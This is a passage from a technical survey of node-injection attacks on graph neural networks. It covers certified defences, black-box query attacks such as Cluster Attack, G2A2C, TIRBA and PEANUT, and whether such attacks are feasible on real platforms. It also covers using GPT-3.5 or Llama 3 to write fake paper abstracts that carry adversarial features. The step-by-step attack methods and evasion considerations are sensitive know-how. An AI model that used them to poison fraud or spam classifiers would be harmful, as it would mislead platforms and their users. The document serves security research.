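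A less obvious drawback is that the random deletion treats real and injected links alike, so a real paper with five links loses them all as often as an injected node with five does. To guarantee anything against ten such nodes, $\tilde p$ must be above one half, so each must be cut off in at least 93% of the random graphs. A real paper with five links then also has no neighbours in at least 93% of its votes. The model is robust largely because it classifies papers from their own words, as an MLP does. Lai and colleagues report only settings in which clean accuracy exceeds an MLP's, so the links still contribute something, perhaps mainly during training.

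The poisoning figures in the table come from a variant that leaves isolated nodes out of both training and voting. Every vote then uses some neighbours, which is why clean accuracy is higher. But the variant's guarantee assumes that an attacker never gives a node more new links than it originally had. An attacker who linked ten injected nodes to a paper with four neighbours, as AFGSM could, would break that assumption.

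The guaranteed accuracy is also far lower than the accuracy measured under actual attacks. When Lai and colleagues injected 50 nodes into Cora-ML in an attack with HAO, the same variant still classified 76.2% of nodes correctly but could guarantee only 2.1%. Part of that gap arises because the attack was weak, since even an undefended GCN scored 76.4%. Another version, which deleted less, scored 80.8% under the same attack but could guarantee nothing. A defender therefore has to choose between higher accuracy under known attacks and a guarantee against unknown ones.

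The researchers also adapted the method to film recommendations for 943 users, where an injected node is a fake user with up to ten ratings. Without an attack, 20.9% of the recommended films appeared in the user's held-out ratings. The method guaranteed that this share would be at least 8.1% with three fake users and 1.8% with ten.

### Certifying many nodes together

This certificate checks each target separately and assumes the attacker can spend the whole budget on each one. A real attacker has to attack all the targets with a single altered graph. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) use this restriction in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* to guarantee more predictions under evasion attacks.

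They keep the random deletion but count only the injected links that can reach a given target. For a two-layer GNN, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the numbers of one-step and two-step paths from injected nodes to the target. The chance that at least one path survives is at most

$$1 - p_1^{\,m_1}\,p_2^{\,m_2}, \qquad p_i = 1 - \big((1-p_e)(1-p_n)\big)^i.$$

The prediction is safe if this is less than half the lead, $(p_A - p_B)/2$. With the deletion rates from the worked example, a direct path survives one time in 50 and a two-step path one time in 2,500.

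Suppose the GNN has only one layer, so that only direct links matter. The target in the example has a lead of 0.65, and the attacker needs 20 direct links to bring the bound above 0.325. With 150 injected nodes and five links each, the attacker could send 20 links to any target, so a certificate that checks targets one by one would guarantee nothing. But the attacker has only 750 links in total, which is enough for 37 such targets. If there were 1,000 targets like this one, at least 963 predictions would be safe, though the defender couldn't say in advance which.

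With two layers and targets that have different leads, finding the attacker's best plan is a hard integer problem. Lai and colleagues relax it to a linear program, which can be solved quickly, by allowing fractions of links and partly broken predictions. The guarantee remains valid because the relaxation only gives the attacker extra options, so it can overestimate the damage but never underestimate it.

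On Citeseer, with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, the share of guaranteed predictions rose from 0% to 81.2%, and the calculation took about a minute. This share counts predictions that can't change, whether or not they are correct, so a model that ignored every link would score 100%.

### Guarantees without sampling

Both certificates rely on random samples, so a guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. A deterministic certificate removes that chance by using a fixed set of votes. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* describes one such design for image classifiers. The design divides the training data into fixed groups and trains a model on each. An attacker who adds one example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote.

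On a graph, one injected node can affect several groups through its links. Suppose a defender used a fixed rule to assign every possible link to one of 100 groups, then classified each target once per group using only that group's links. An injected node with five links could change at most five votes. If the vote without an attack were 80 to 15, the attacker would need to change 33 votes to win, so six such nodes could not change the prediction. The defender would need only 100 votes instead of 100,000, but each vote would use about 1% of the links, so most papers would again have no neighbours in most votes.

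### Certified budgets and attack budgets

The certificates already cover the smallest attacks. G-NIA and JANUS can work with one injected node and one link. Greedy's attacks on single targets used three nodes with about five links each. On Cora-ML, node-aware bi-smoothing guarantees correct predictions for 73% of test nodes against any evasion attack of that size.

The guarantees still do not cover larger attacks, especially when injected nodes have many links. At the deletion rates in the worked example, the same target is safe against 51 injected nodes with five links each, but only 14 with 20 links each and five with 100 each. Chen, Yang and colleagues injected 60 nodes with 20 links each into Cora, and the KDD Cup allowed 500 with 100 links each. A defender could get some guarantee against the KDD Cup budget by deleting 99% of nodes and 90% of links, but each of a paper's own links would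 then survive in at most one in 1,000 random graphs.

The collective certificate and GANI's main tests use the same budget of injected nodes, 5%. But GANI poisons the training data, and the certificate covers only evasion, meaning attacks at prediction time. CANA is an evasion attack, but it injects four times as many nodes.

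## 2022 to 2026: attacks that see only the model's answers

When an attacker designs nodes on a surrogate model, the attack's success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target model. TDGIA's damage to the KDD Cup defences, for example, varied widely with the choice of surrogate. An attacker who can query the target model relies less on this resemblance, because they can add a trial node, see how the model's answer changes and adjust the node.

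### What a query reveals

Black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they can see.

- *No queries.* The attacker has only the graph and perhaps some labels, and relies on a surrogate, as TDGIA does.
- *Predicted labels.* The model returns the class of a node and nothing else.
- *Class scores.* The model also returns a score or probability for every class.
- *Node embeddings.* The attacker can read the model's internal representation of each node.

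The worked example shows why scores are much more useful to an attacker than labels. One injected node at (0, 1) changes the target's average from (0.87, 0.13) to (0.65, 0.35). The label is still class 1, so an attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing. With scores, the attacker can see that the lead of class 1 has fallen from 0.73 to 0.30, so adding more nodes of this kind should work.

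Most query-based injection attacks use scores. *PEANUT* mentions an earlier attack that needs only labels, but that attack changes the class of a whole graph rather than that of a single node.

Querying a GNN is also harder than querying an image classifier, which accepts any new picture. The trial node has to be in the graph when the GNN classifies the target. Researchers can run the model on thousands of altered copies of a graph, but an outsider would usually have to alter the real graph.

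### Cluster Attack: sharing a node among similar targets

An injected node that targets several nodes must use the same features against all of them. *Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) reduces conflicts between targets by grouping those that are vulnerable to similar features. The attacker sees only the targets, their direct neighbours and the class scores of these nodes. Each target gets one new link, and injected nodes do not link to one another.

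Choosing the links then amounts to dividing the targets into groups, one for each injected node. Ten targets and four injected nodes allow $4^{10}$ divisions, or about a million. To avoid searching them all, the attack first finds each target's *adversarial vulnerability*, the features that would do the most harm in a single injected neighbour:

$$AV(v) = \arg\min_{x}\ L\big(G \text{ with a node of features } x \text{ linked only to } v\big).$$

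The loss $L$ is lower when the model is closer to the wrong class that the attacker wants. The attack runs as follows.

1. Link an injected node to one target and give it random features.
2. If features are 0 or 1, flip one at a time, query the model, and keep each flip that lowers the loss. If they are continuous, query small random changes and estimate the gradient from the results.
3. Repeat for every target.
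4. Group the targets using k-means, a standard method that keeps each group's members close to the group's average. Here the program compares their vulnerabilities.
5. Link one injected node to each group, start its features at the group's average, and refine them with more queries.

Under some smoothness assumptions, the cost of sharing nodes has a limit:

$$L(G') - L(G^*) \le (M-m)\sum_{\text{groups}}\ \sum_{v \in \text{group}} \|AV(v)-c\|^2.$$

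$G'$ is the graph this attack produces, $G^*$ is the best possible one, and $c$ is a group's average. $M$ and $m$ bound how quickly a target's loss rises as the injected features move away from its vulnerability. If the members of each group have nearly the same vulnerability, sharing weakens the attack only slightly. The bound does not account for influence from nodes more than one step away.

The table gives the share of targets that four injected nodes forced into a wrong class the attacker chose. "Nettack" here means a version of that attack that adds nodes one at a time.

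| Targets | Cora, Nettack | Cora, Cluster Attack | Citeseer, Nettack | Citeseer, G-NIA | Citeseer, Cluster Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Cluster Attack has its largest lead with three targets, when each can have its own injected node and grouping is unnecessary. With ten targets, where grouping should matter most, it beats Nettack by only two or three percentage points. Grouping does help, since the attack did worse when it grouped targets by random vulnerabilities. Cluster Attack also had less access than G-NIA, which could use the target model's gradients.

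On larger graphs, an attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label. With four injected nodes and 12 targets, Cluster Attack succeeded on 67% of targets in ogbn-arxiv and 15% in Reddit, while TDGIA succeeded on 45% and 9%. The low rates on Reddit support the earlier doubt about G-NIA's success rate of almost 100%, which was measured on a sample that had lost most of its links.

The attack's loss can include an extra term that penalises accidental changes to the labels of the targets' neighbours. Giving this term more weight left more of those labels unchanged. The main results are for the attack without this term.

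*Cluster Attack* uses one query per feature for each target and for each injected node, although its abstract describes the number of queries as small. Cora has 1,433 features, so an attack with ten targets and four injected nodes needs $14 \times 1{,}433$, or about 20,000 queries. The same attack on Citeseer needs about 52,000. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that the attack still worked well with 40% as many queries, which is about 8,000 on Cora.

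### GA2C and G2A2C: learning from rewards

Cluster Attack starts from scratch for each new set of targets. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) instead introduces GA2C, which trains a program to attack many targets. GA2C creates only 0/1 features, while its successor G2A2C, from *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022), can also create continuous ones. Like NIPA, both methods treat injection as a sequence of decisions and use reinforcement learning, but they attack an already trained model.

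- The *state* is the graph as altered so far, including the injected features.
- The *actions* come in a fixed order. The program creates a node's features, then adds its links one at a time.
- The *reward* for a link is the resulting rise in the target model's loss, with a bonus if the label changes. Creating a node earns nothing until it has a link, because an isolated node has no effect.
- The *episode* ends when the label changes or the budget runs out.

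The loss measures how far the model has moved from its own original prediction, so the attacker does not need true labels.

A2C stands for advantage actor-critic, a standard training method. The actor consists of two neural networks, one for features and one for links. A third network, the critic, predicts the total reward still to come. Training minimises

$$-\log p(a_t \mid G_t)\,\big(R_t - V(G_t)\big), \qquad R_t = \sum_{j \ge t} 0.95^{\,j-t}\, r_j.$$

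$R_t$ is the reward that followed action $a_t$, with later rewards counting slightly less, and $V(G_t)$ is the critic's prediction of it. If the reward exceeds the prediction, the actor becomes more likely to choose that action again. Q-learning, which NIPA used, would have to score every possible action, and choosing 20 words out of 1,000 already gives more than $10^{41}$ combinations.

For binary features, the feature network gives each feature a score, adds random noise and rounds the result to 0 or 1. For continuous features, it outputs a mean and a spread for each one, then draws a random value from that distribution. A penalty discourages features that differ too much from real ones. Ju and colleagues call G2A2C "gradient-free" because it does not use the target model's gradients, although the attacker's own networks are still trained with gradients.

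The table shows the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified when the attacker could add one node with one link per target. TDGIA and G-NIA used a GCN surrogate.

| Graph | Features | No attack | TDGIA | G-NIA | G2A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0 or 1 | 18.4 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 36.3 |
| Citeseer | 0 or 1 | 21.1 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 |
| Amazon Computers | 0 or 1 | 24.4 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
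| Amazon Photo | 0 or 1 | 17.8 | 32.5 | 25.2 | 33.6 |
| ogbn-products sample | continuous | 24.3 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 97.4 |
| Reddit sample | continuous | 8.5 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| Pubmed | continuous | 21.9 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| Wiki CS | continuous | 21.3 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 86.6 |

Success depended far more on whether features were continuous than on which attack the researchers used. G2A2C's success on Wiki CS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, is surprising because the graph's nodes average about 37 links. One new neighbour among so many needs extreme features to change a label. G2A2C's penalty discourages extreme values but does not forbid them, which may explain part of this success.

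*Let Graph be the Go Board* argues that surrogate attacks work less well when the surrogate's design differs from the target's. If so, G2A2C's lead should grow when the target is not a GCN. The researchers tested three other models on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and in seven of the nine cases G2A2C's lead over the better of TDGIA and G-NIA was smaller than it was against a GCN. The main exception was APPNP on Pubmed, where the lead grew from 6 points to 13. G2A2C's advantage may therefore come mostly from direct feedback from the trained model or from a better search, rather than from avoiding a mismatch in design.

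An experiment with GA2C suggests how much less effective the attack would be if the attacker couldn't see the model's scores. The table gives a GCN's accuracy when the attacker injects three nodes per target, each with an average number of links.

| Reward | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| Rise in loss | 57.1 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Changed labels only | 71.3 | 56.4 | 59.8 |

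With the label-only reward, the attack kept about three quarters of its damage on Citeseer and Pubmed, but less than half on Cora. Hiding the scores entirely might weaken the attack further, because the critic in the experiment still had access to them.

Neither paper gives the number of queries. Each trial link needs one query, and GA2C trains until 100 rounds pass without improvement. If each round covers all 1,000 test nodes, those last 100 rounds alone take at least 100,000 queries. *PEANUT* reports that G2A2C took so long to run that it was repeated only three to five times, compared with ten for the other methods.

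### Coordinating features and links

Lan and Yuan keep the actor-critic method but try to coordinate features and links better. Their attack, TIRBA, makes three main changes.

- The feature and link networks exchange what they have learned about the target's surroundings before either makes a choice.
- The program finds the class that the model considers second most likely for the target. It then averages the features of accessible nodes in that class and steers the injected features towards this average.
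- The critic compares the target with its original neighbours, so it can tell how far the injection has moved the target away from them.

The program still chooses features before links. The first link always goes to the target, and the program chooses more links only if the budget allows. The main experiments allow one link, so they do not test the link network's choices. In a separate test on Cora and Pubmed, larger link budgets increased the damage, but with diminishing returns.

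Removing the step that steers features towards the second most likely class weakened the attack more than removing either of the other two changes. Following AFGSM's earlier formula similarly meant filling a fake paper with words that the model associates with a rival class.

The table shows GCN misclassification rates with one injected node and one link per target.

| Graph | No attack | Random | G2A2C | PGD | TIRBA |
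|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.8 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 48.0 | 63.8 |
| Citeseer | 31.6 | 37.0 | 53.7 | 58.6 | 74.0 |
| Cora-ML | 21.5 | 22.8 | 35.2 | 52.4 | 58.9 |
| Pubmed | 23.7 | 62.8 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 88.8 |

TIRBA was also the strongest attack against three other models, beating the next best by 4 to 26 points. PGD beat G2A2C on three of the four graphs, so an attack that learns from queries is not always stronger than one that uses gradients. On Pubmed, even injecting a random node raised the error rate to 62.8%, so TIRBA's design accounts for only part of its 88.8%.

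The results on Cora and Citeseer may also depend on features that no real paper could have. TIRBA's formula produces values between 0 and 1 and, unlike G2A2C's, does not round them, so every injected feature is slightly above zero. The stated budget limits the number of nonzero features, but the training penalty limits the sum of the features instead. If the researchers did not round the features before testing, TIRBA avoided the restriction that makes these graphs difficult to attack.

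TIRBA needs the target's class scores, and the paper does not report how many queries it uses.

### PEANUT: one query and no training

*PEANUT* does not need the search. The attacker queries the model once on the original graph and calculates all the new links from the result. For node classification, the attack needs only class scores, but it needs them for every node in the graph. For tasks on whole graphs, it needs internal embeddings.

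By default, the injected nodes have no features and act as relays. Each one collects information from the real nodes it links to, mixes it and passes the mixture back. In a linearised two-layer GCN, if the existing link weights stay fixed, the scores change by

$$Z' - Z = B B^{T} X W.$$

$B$ again holds the links between original and injected nodes, but they can now have any strength. The attacker wants the largest possible change while the squares of all the link strengths add up to at most $\Delta^2$. The solution is

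$$B = \Delta\, u\, v^{T},$$

where $v$ is any vector of length 1 and $u$ is the dominant eigenvector of $(XW)(XW)^T$. This eigenvector gives each node one number, and together the numbers capture the strongest pattern in the nodes' scores. The attacker does not know $XW$, so the attack uses the model's output $Z$ in its place. It also sets negative link strengths to zero, because a model's owner could easily filter them out.

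Substituting the solution gives $Z' - Z = \Delta^2 u\,(u^T X W)$, which pushes every node's scores along the same line, so a strong enough push can put every node in one class. In one test on Cora, where the attacker could write directly into the model's matrix of link weights, adding two nodes lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 27.7% and the class-averaged F1 score to 6.2%. A model that gave every node the same label and was correct for 27.7% of them would have the same F1 score.

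In the more realistic tests, the model calculates its own link weights after the injection. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a linearised GCN lost when injected nodes equalled 5% of the graph. "Random" also uses links of varying strength but chooses them at random.

| Graph | PEANUT | Random | ATDGIA | TDGIA | G2A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 41.6 | 33.3 | 28.3 | 16.0 | 9.8 |
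| Citeseer | 8.9 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Pubmed | 35.5 | 29.4 | 11.4 | 5.5 | 20.1 |

The random version did most of the damage that PEANUT did, which suggests that the main advantage is being able to use weak links. The budget limits the sum of the squared link strengths, so a link with a strength of 0.04 uses only 0.0016 of it. On Cora, the budget would allow about 625 ordinary links, or about 366,000 weak ones if it were spread evenly over every pair of real and injected nodes. The weak links would have a total strength of about 15,000. Real citations cannot be partial, so an attacker could not create these weak links by adding fake papers to a citation network.

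When the injected nodes equaled 1% of the graph's nodes, PEANUT lowered accuracy on Cora by 0.7 points, less than ATDGIA or G2A2C did. The comparison was unfair to G2A2C, which normally gives each target its own injected nodes, because here a small number of injected nodes was shared across the whole graph.

Models that average over neighbours resisted the default attack, because weak links have little effect on an average. GraphSAGE lost only about 3 points on Cora, whereas GIN, which sums neighbours' features, lost 50. But when the injected nodes had random features instead of none, GraphSAGE lost 55 points.

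### Tasks on whole graphs

Some GNNs make one prediction for an entire graph, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. They compute an embedding for every atom, combine the embeddings into a single vector and make the prediction from it. *PEANUT* attacks these models by reading the atoms' embeddings before the model combines them, then adding nodes to each molecule. The paper describes its experiments as the first systematic test of injection on graph regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

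With five injected nodes per molecule, PEANUT raised a GIN's error from 0.42 to 0.86 on ESOL, a set of solubility measurements, and from 1.55 to 8.24 on the larger AQSOL. On three of the five datasets, it did more damage than four simpler ways of choosing link strengths. On AQSOL, random strengths did more damage than PEANUT, raising the error to 9.68.

PEANUT also lowered accuracy on six graph classification datasets, but a larger budget did not always lower it further. The attack changes the model's scores as much as it can, regardless of direction, so it sometimes raises the correct class's score.

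These results are weak evidence about real attacks on chemistry models. A paper keeps its subject when a new paper cites it, but adding atoms to a molecule makes a different molecule, which may have a different solubility. The injected nodes also have no chemical element and only fractional bonds, so a program that checked for valid molecules would reject the altered ones.

Traffic forecasting is a more natural setting for links of varying strength, because road sensors that are closer together have stronger links. On a network of 325 sensors, PEANUT's largest injection raised the average error from 1.79 to 2.62. Setting link strengths only by each sensor's number of links raised it to 2.91. On a network of 1,026 sensors, even random strengths did more than twice as much damage as PEANUT.

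### Access on a deployed service

The table compares what each attack needs.

| Attack | Output the attacker reads | Queries | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | none | none | the graph, training labels and a surrogate |
| Cluster Attack | class scores of targets and their neighbours | about 20,000 for ten targets in Cora | the targets' neighbourhoods |
| GA2C and G2A2C | class scores of targets | at least one per trial link | links and features of the graph |
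| TIRBA | class scores of targets | at least one per trial link | features of nodes in the rival class |
| PEANUT, node tasks | class scores of all nodes | one | fractional links to most nodes |
| PEANUT, whole-graph tasks | embeddings of all nodes | one per graph | fractional links to most nodes |

A deployed service is more likely to reveal predicted labels than to give any of the other three levels of access, because users can often see whether it has removed a post or blocked an account. None of the query-based attacks in the table works from labels alone. A spam or fraud filter has little reason to publish class scores, though a company that sells predictions might provide them. Embeddings are usually internal. *PEANUT* justifies assuming access to them by pointing to systems that pass embeddings between components, but an outsider would still need a way to read them.

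Cluster Attack makes the most realistic assumption about the graph, since a user can often see an account's immediate connections. But 20,000 queries on a live platform could mean changing a fake account's profile thousands of times and waiting for a new classification each time. PEANUT avoids this, but its attacker has to set fractional link strengths, which users of most platforms cannot do.

None of the five papers on these attacks tests a detector for suspicious query patterns or a service that rounds its scores. Only Wang, Hao and colleagues test a limit on queries, and their attack became less successful as the limit fell. A limit of 1,000 queries per user would prevent an attacker from trying each of Cora's 1,433 words once against a single target, unless they used multiple accounts.

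Checking links might stop PEANUT, though a query limit would not. With 5% injected nodes on Cora, the Jaccard defence's similarity check reduced the accuracy loss to 0.4 points, although its stricter setting also lowered clean accuracy by about three points. With SVD, which replaces the table of links with a simplified approximation, accuracy still fell by about 35 points. Where links should be 0 or 1, a model's owner could reject any other value, which would rule out the attack in its basic form. *PEANUT* tests a version with ordinary links, but only on the regression tasks, and lists improving it as future work.

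## Whether injection could be carried out on a real platform

Researchers usually justify injection attacks as more realistic than changing a graph's existing nodes and links. Wang, Cheng and colleagues made this argument about social networks in 2018. An attacker only has to register an account to add a node, but would have to log in as an existing user or break into the company's servers to change that user's links or profile. In 2020, Wang, Luo and colleagues added that new accounts on sites such as Twitter and Weibo can follow existing users or comment on the same posts. They also suggested that if a lender judges customers partly by their connections, criminals could raise their credit scores by connecting to people with high ones.

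Zou and colleagues made the same case for citation graphs in 2021. A published paper's references are hard to change, but a fraudster can upload a fake paper that cites whatever they like. The strongest argument that injection is realistic is that platforms invite strangers to add accounts, papers and products, so an attacker can start without breaking into anything.

To change a prediction, an attacker needs more than permission to add a node. The attacker also has to obtain the right links, and the model has to pass information along them towards the target. The attacker must know enough to design the nodes, and their features have to match something a person could post. The nodes must also remain in the graph until the model makes its prediction.

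### Links that need someone else's consent

In the equations, the attacker can fill in any entry of the block $B$, up to a budget. Whether this is possible on a real platform depends on what a link represents. An author can cite any paper without permission, and a user can follow most public accounts, but a friend request creates no link until the other person accepts it.

In some product graphs, such as the two Amazon datasets used in *Navigating the Black Box*, a link means that customers often buy or view two products together. A seller can list a fake product and write its title, but would need fake customers to view or buy it together with a competitor's product often enough to create a link. The paper's attack skips this step and adds the links directly to the dataset.

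*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) argues that attackers on a social network usually control only a few bot accounts, which are unlikely to be prominent. Its attack therefore changes the features of a small number of existing nodes with few links. An injection attacker can register more accounts, but can't make a celebrity follow them back. If a model uses only links that both users have agreed to, a fake follower has no direct influence on the celebrity's label.

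The attacker can instead attack indirectly through the target's neighbours, but this does less damage. *Navigating the Black Box* measured the difference using ten fake products per target, each with one link. On Fitness-small, a sample of 8,886 fitness products, the direct attack changed a GCN's prediction for 85.8% of targets and the indirect attack for 43.5%. On Books-History, a graph of 41,551 history books, the direct attack succeeded on 33.3% of targets and the indirect attack on 20.3%.

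### Citation links that run both ways

New papers can influence the papers they cite only because most experiments treat citations as two-way links. A defender could instead let each paper collect information only from the papers it cites. Suppose a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ of the adjacency matrix now means that paper $i$ cites paper $j$. The attacker chooses the references of the new papers but can't add references to the old ones, so the matrix becomes

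$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ R & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad (A')^2 = \begin{bmatrix} A^2 & 0 \\ RA + CR & C^2 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $R$ holds the citations from injected papers to original ones. The upper right block stays zero however many layers the model has. At prediction time, injected papers therefore can't affect any existing paper, whatever their features. In the worked example, if the target cites both of its neighbours, its average stays at (0.87, 0.13) even when a paper with features (−2, 2) cites it. The argument assumes that the model's link weights do not depend on how often other papers cite a paper, because an attacker can raise that number.

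This is consistent with the lemma that injection can affect nearly every GNN, because the lemma allows new links in either direction, including a citation from an old paper to a new one.

Wang, Luo and colleagues say that their algorithms extend easily to directed graphs. The calculations may extend easily, but AFGSM would have nothing to optimise if no information flowed from new nodes to old ones. In a citation graph, the attack would still work if the directed model passed information from the citing paper to the cited one.

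One-way links also have drawbacks. A paper whose references are all missing from the dataset would have no neighbours, and the model could not use genuine later citations as evidence about an older paper. A company looking for bots may particularly want to know who follows an account. One-way links would not prevent poisoning either.

### What the attacker has to know

Zou et al. and Chen, Yang et al. both assume that the attacker can get the graph and the training labels. This is plausible for citation graphs, because the papers and their references are public and a reader can usually guess a paper's field from its abstract. But a social platform may hide its users' connections, and it is unlikely to publish which accounts it has labelled as fraudulent.

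Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker might know roughly what kind of model a platform uses, but not its weights, its predictions or its training labels. They show how much the graph alone can reveal. For a GNN with $L$ layers, they give node $i$ the score

$$I_i = \sum_j \big[M^L\big]_{ji},$$

where $M_{ji}$ is the chance that a random walk at node $j$ moves to node $i$ in one step. A node has a high score when walks from many starting points end there, and these nodes also tend to have the most influence on a GNN's output.

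Choosing nodes by this score increased the model's loss but did not increase its errors much, partly because the chosen nodes often influenced the same targets. Ma and colleagues added a correction that spreads the attack out, and the error rate then rose significantly. An attacker can use the graph to choose which nodes to alter, but still needs some knowledge of the features to decide how to alter them.

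Labels are more useful for the features. *Navigating the Black Box* reports that two attacks, TDGIA and WTGIA, became much less successful when their surrogate was trained on different data from the target model. The attacker in that paper has the true labels of 10% of the test nodes, and uses the surrogate's predictions as labels for other nodes when the surrogate is more than 75% confident.

A company can also use features that its users don't see or write, such as login history. An attacker can influence some of these, for example by letting fake accounts age before using them, but can't optimise a feature without knowing it exists.

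### Retraining and cleaning

Chen, Yang and colleagues train the model on a clean graph and keep it fixed during the attack, as does *Graph Robustness Benchmark*. A real platform gains nodes all the time, and its owner may retrain the model on them. Retraining does not necessarily help the defender, since the damage from Greedy persisted after retraining and AFGSM was designed to attack models that are retrained.

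*GRAPHTEXTACK* tests an attack of this kind on GNNs whose features come from a language model. The attack adds one node at a time. It begins with random candidates, each of which combines a set of links with a class to imitate, and scores them by

$$\text{fitness} = \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{conf}} + \beta\,\text{PR}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{conf}}$ is the average change in the model's confidence for nodes within two steps of the new one, which the attacker measures with queries. PR is the new node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph. A genetic algorithm, as in GANI, improves the candidates, and the program injects the best one. The score stands in for the attacker's real goal because the attacker can't measure the effect on training directly.

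The table shows accuracy after retraining when injected nodes equal 5% of the graph. The "preferential" attack favours connecting to nodes that already have many links.

| | Cora | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.95 | 71.65 | 75.44 |
| Preferential | 72.39 | 50.97 | 69.27 |
| GRAPHTEXTACK | 62.02 | 42.05 | 66.61 |

The preferential attack did 45% as much damage as GRAPHTEXTACK on Cora and about 70% as much on the other two graphs. Much of the effect therefore came from the number of new nodes and links. On ogbn-arxiv, adding 5% more nodes means adding almost 8,500 fake papers.

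Getting so many papers onto a real platform and keeping them there would be difficult. If the platform's owner deletes them before the model retrains, the attack fails. Camouflage can help against detectors that examine the graph, but a platform may have other evidence of an attack, such as hundreds of registrations from one address.

Even if the fake nodes remain, genuine activity can reverse their effect. In the worked example, the target's original neighbourhood favoured class 1 by a total of 2.2, and one injected node favoured class 2 by 4. If three new genuine neighbours each favour class 1 by 0.7, the total for class 1 rises to 4.3, which exceeds 4, and the model predicts the correct label again.

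### Why an optimised vector may match no text

Most injection attacks produce a feature vector for each new node. On a platform that hosts papers, however, an attacker can only upload text, which the platform's owner converts into a vector with an encoder. The attacker therefore needs a text that the encoder will turn into the desired vector, and such a text may not exist.

The simplest encoder is a bag of words, which produces the 0/1 word features used in Cora. A short list of words is easy to include in an abstract, but a long one is harder, especially if the text must also avoid every other word in the vocabulary.

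Newer encoders use a language model to turn a text into a vector of continuous numbers. One of them, GTR, always produces vectors of length 1. The usual attack budget limits each number separately, so it allows much longer vectors. With 100 features between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the length can reach 5. Even among vectors of length 1, only a small region corresponds to readable text, and it has no known simple boundary that an attacker could use as a constraint.

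Lei, Hu and colleagues point out in *Intruding with Words* (2024) that ignoring the encoder can also expose an attack, because a vector full of small decimals stands out among bag-of-words features.

*GRAPHTEXTACK* draws the features of its injected nodes from real nodes in the chosen class. If it copies whole vectors, an attacker could reproduce them by reposting existing texts, but a check for duplicates would find the reposts. *GRAPHTEXTACK* does not generate new text, and it acknowledges that in some applications an attacker may be unable to control both text and links.

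### Turning vectors into text, or starting with text

Lei and colleagues tried three ways of writing text for injected papers. They attacked three-layer GNNs at prediction time on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. The attacker could inject 60 papers with 20 links each into Cora, 90 with 10 into Citeseer and 400 with 25 into Pubmed. These injections increased the number of links in each graph by more than a fifth.

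The first method, ITGIA, starts with an optimised vector and looks for a matching text.

1. Optimise the injected vectors by gradient, and rescale each one to length 1 after every step.
2. In one version, also use HAO, the reward for resembling neighbours, to bring the vectors closer to those of real papers.
3. Use Vec2Text, a program that reconstructs a text from its GTR vector, to write the paper and correct it 20 times.

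Vec2Text recovers short, ordinary texts from their vectors 66% of the time, but the attack's vectors do not come from ordinary texts. On Cora, the vectors of Vec2Text's output texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to the intended vectors. HAO raised this average to 0.67.

The second method, VTGIA, uses GPT-3.5 to write a title and abstract, then chooses the links. Lei and colleagues tried three prompts: one for a paper unlike its planned neighbours, one for a paper on an unrelated subject such as sport or history, and one for a paper that fits every class at once.

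The table shows a GCN's accuracy when the defender encodes texts with GTR. All the text attacks use MetaGIA to choose links. The second row gives the best result among attacks that inject vectors directly.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.19 | 75.93 | 87.91 |
| Vectors without text | 31.14 | 21.45 | 38.32 |
| ITGIA | 71.35 | 69.39 | 58.96 |
| ITGIA with HAO | 65.77 | 65.11 | 58.56 |
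| VTGIA, unlike neighbours | 80.81 | 73.32 | 77.50 |
| VTGIA, unrelated subject | 82.32 | 73.28 | 78.34 |
| VTGIA, every class at once | 80.78 | 74.16 | 78.48 |

On Cora, an attacker who could inject any vector lowered accuracy by 56 points. When the attacker had to produce text, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points with ITGIA and by about 5 to 6 with VTGIA. Results that assume the attacker controls the vector can therefore greatly overstate the damage someone could do by uploading papers.

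Lei and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, here GPT-2. Perplexity is usually high for nonsense. They compared only the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. WTGIA is the third method.

| Text | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real papers | 110 | 67 | 31 |
| ITGIA | 624 | 705 | 503 |
| ITGIA with HAO | 547 | 380 | 348 |
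| VTGIA, unlike neighbours | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| WTGIA, written by GPT-3.5 | 54 | 61 | 46 |
| WTGIA, written by Llama 3 | 90 | 86 | 56 |

A human reader would recognize the papers ITGIA generates as fake. One begins "of the following: MC Dallas' NSA sign". The papers VTGIA generates read well, but their perplexity is far below that of real papers, so a defender might be able to detect them because they are too predictable.

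### Choosing the words first

The third method, WTGIA, balanced harm and readability best. It optimises a bag of words instead of a continuous vector, which produces a list of words that a language model can try to include in its text.

1. Start each injected paper with no words. Use the gradient to add the most damaging ones, up to a fixed number per paper.
2. Ask a language model to write a title and abstract that contain these words, within a length limit.
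3. Check which words are missing and ask for a correction. Keep the version that uses the most.
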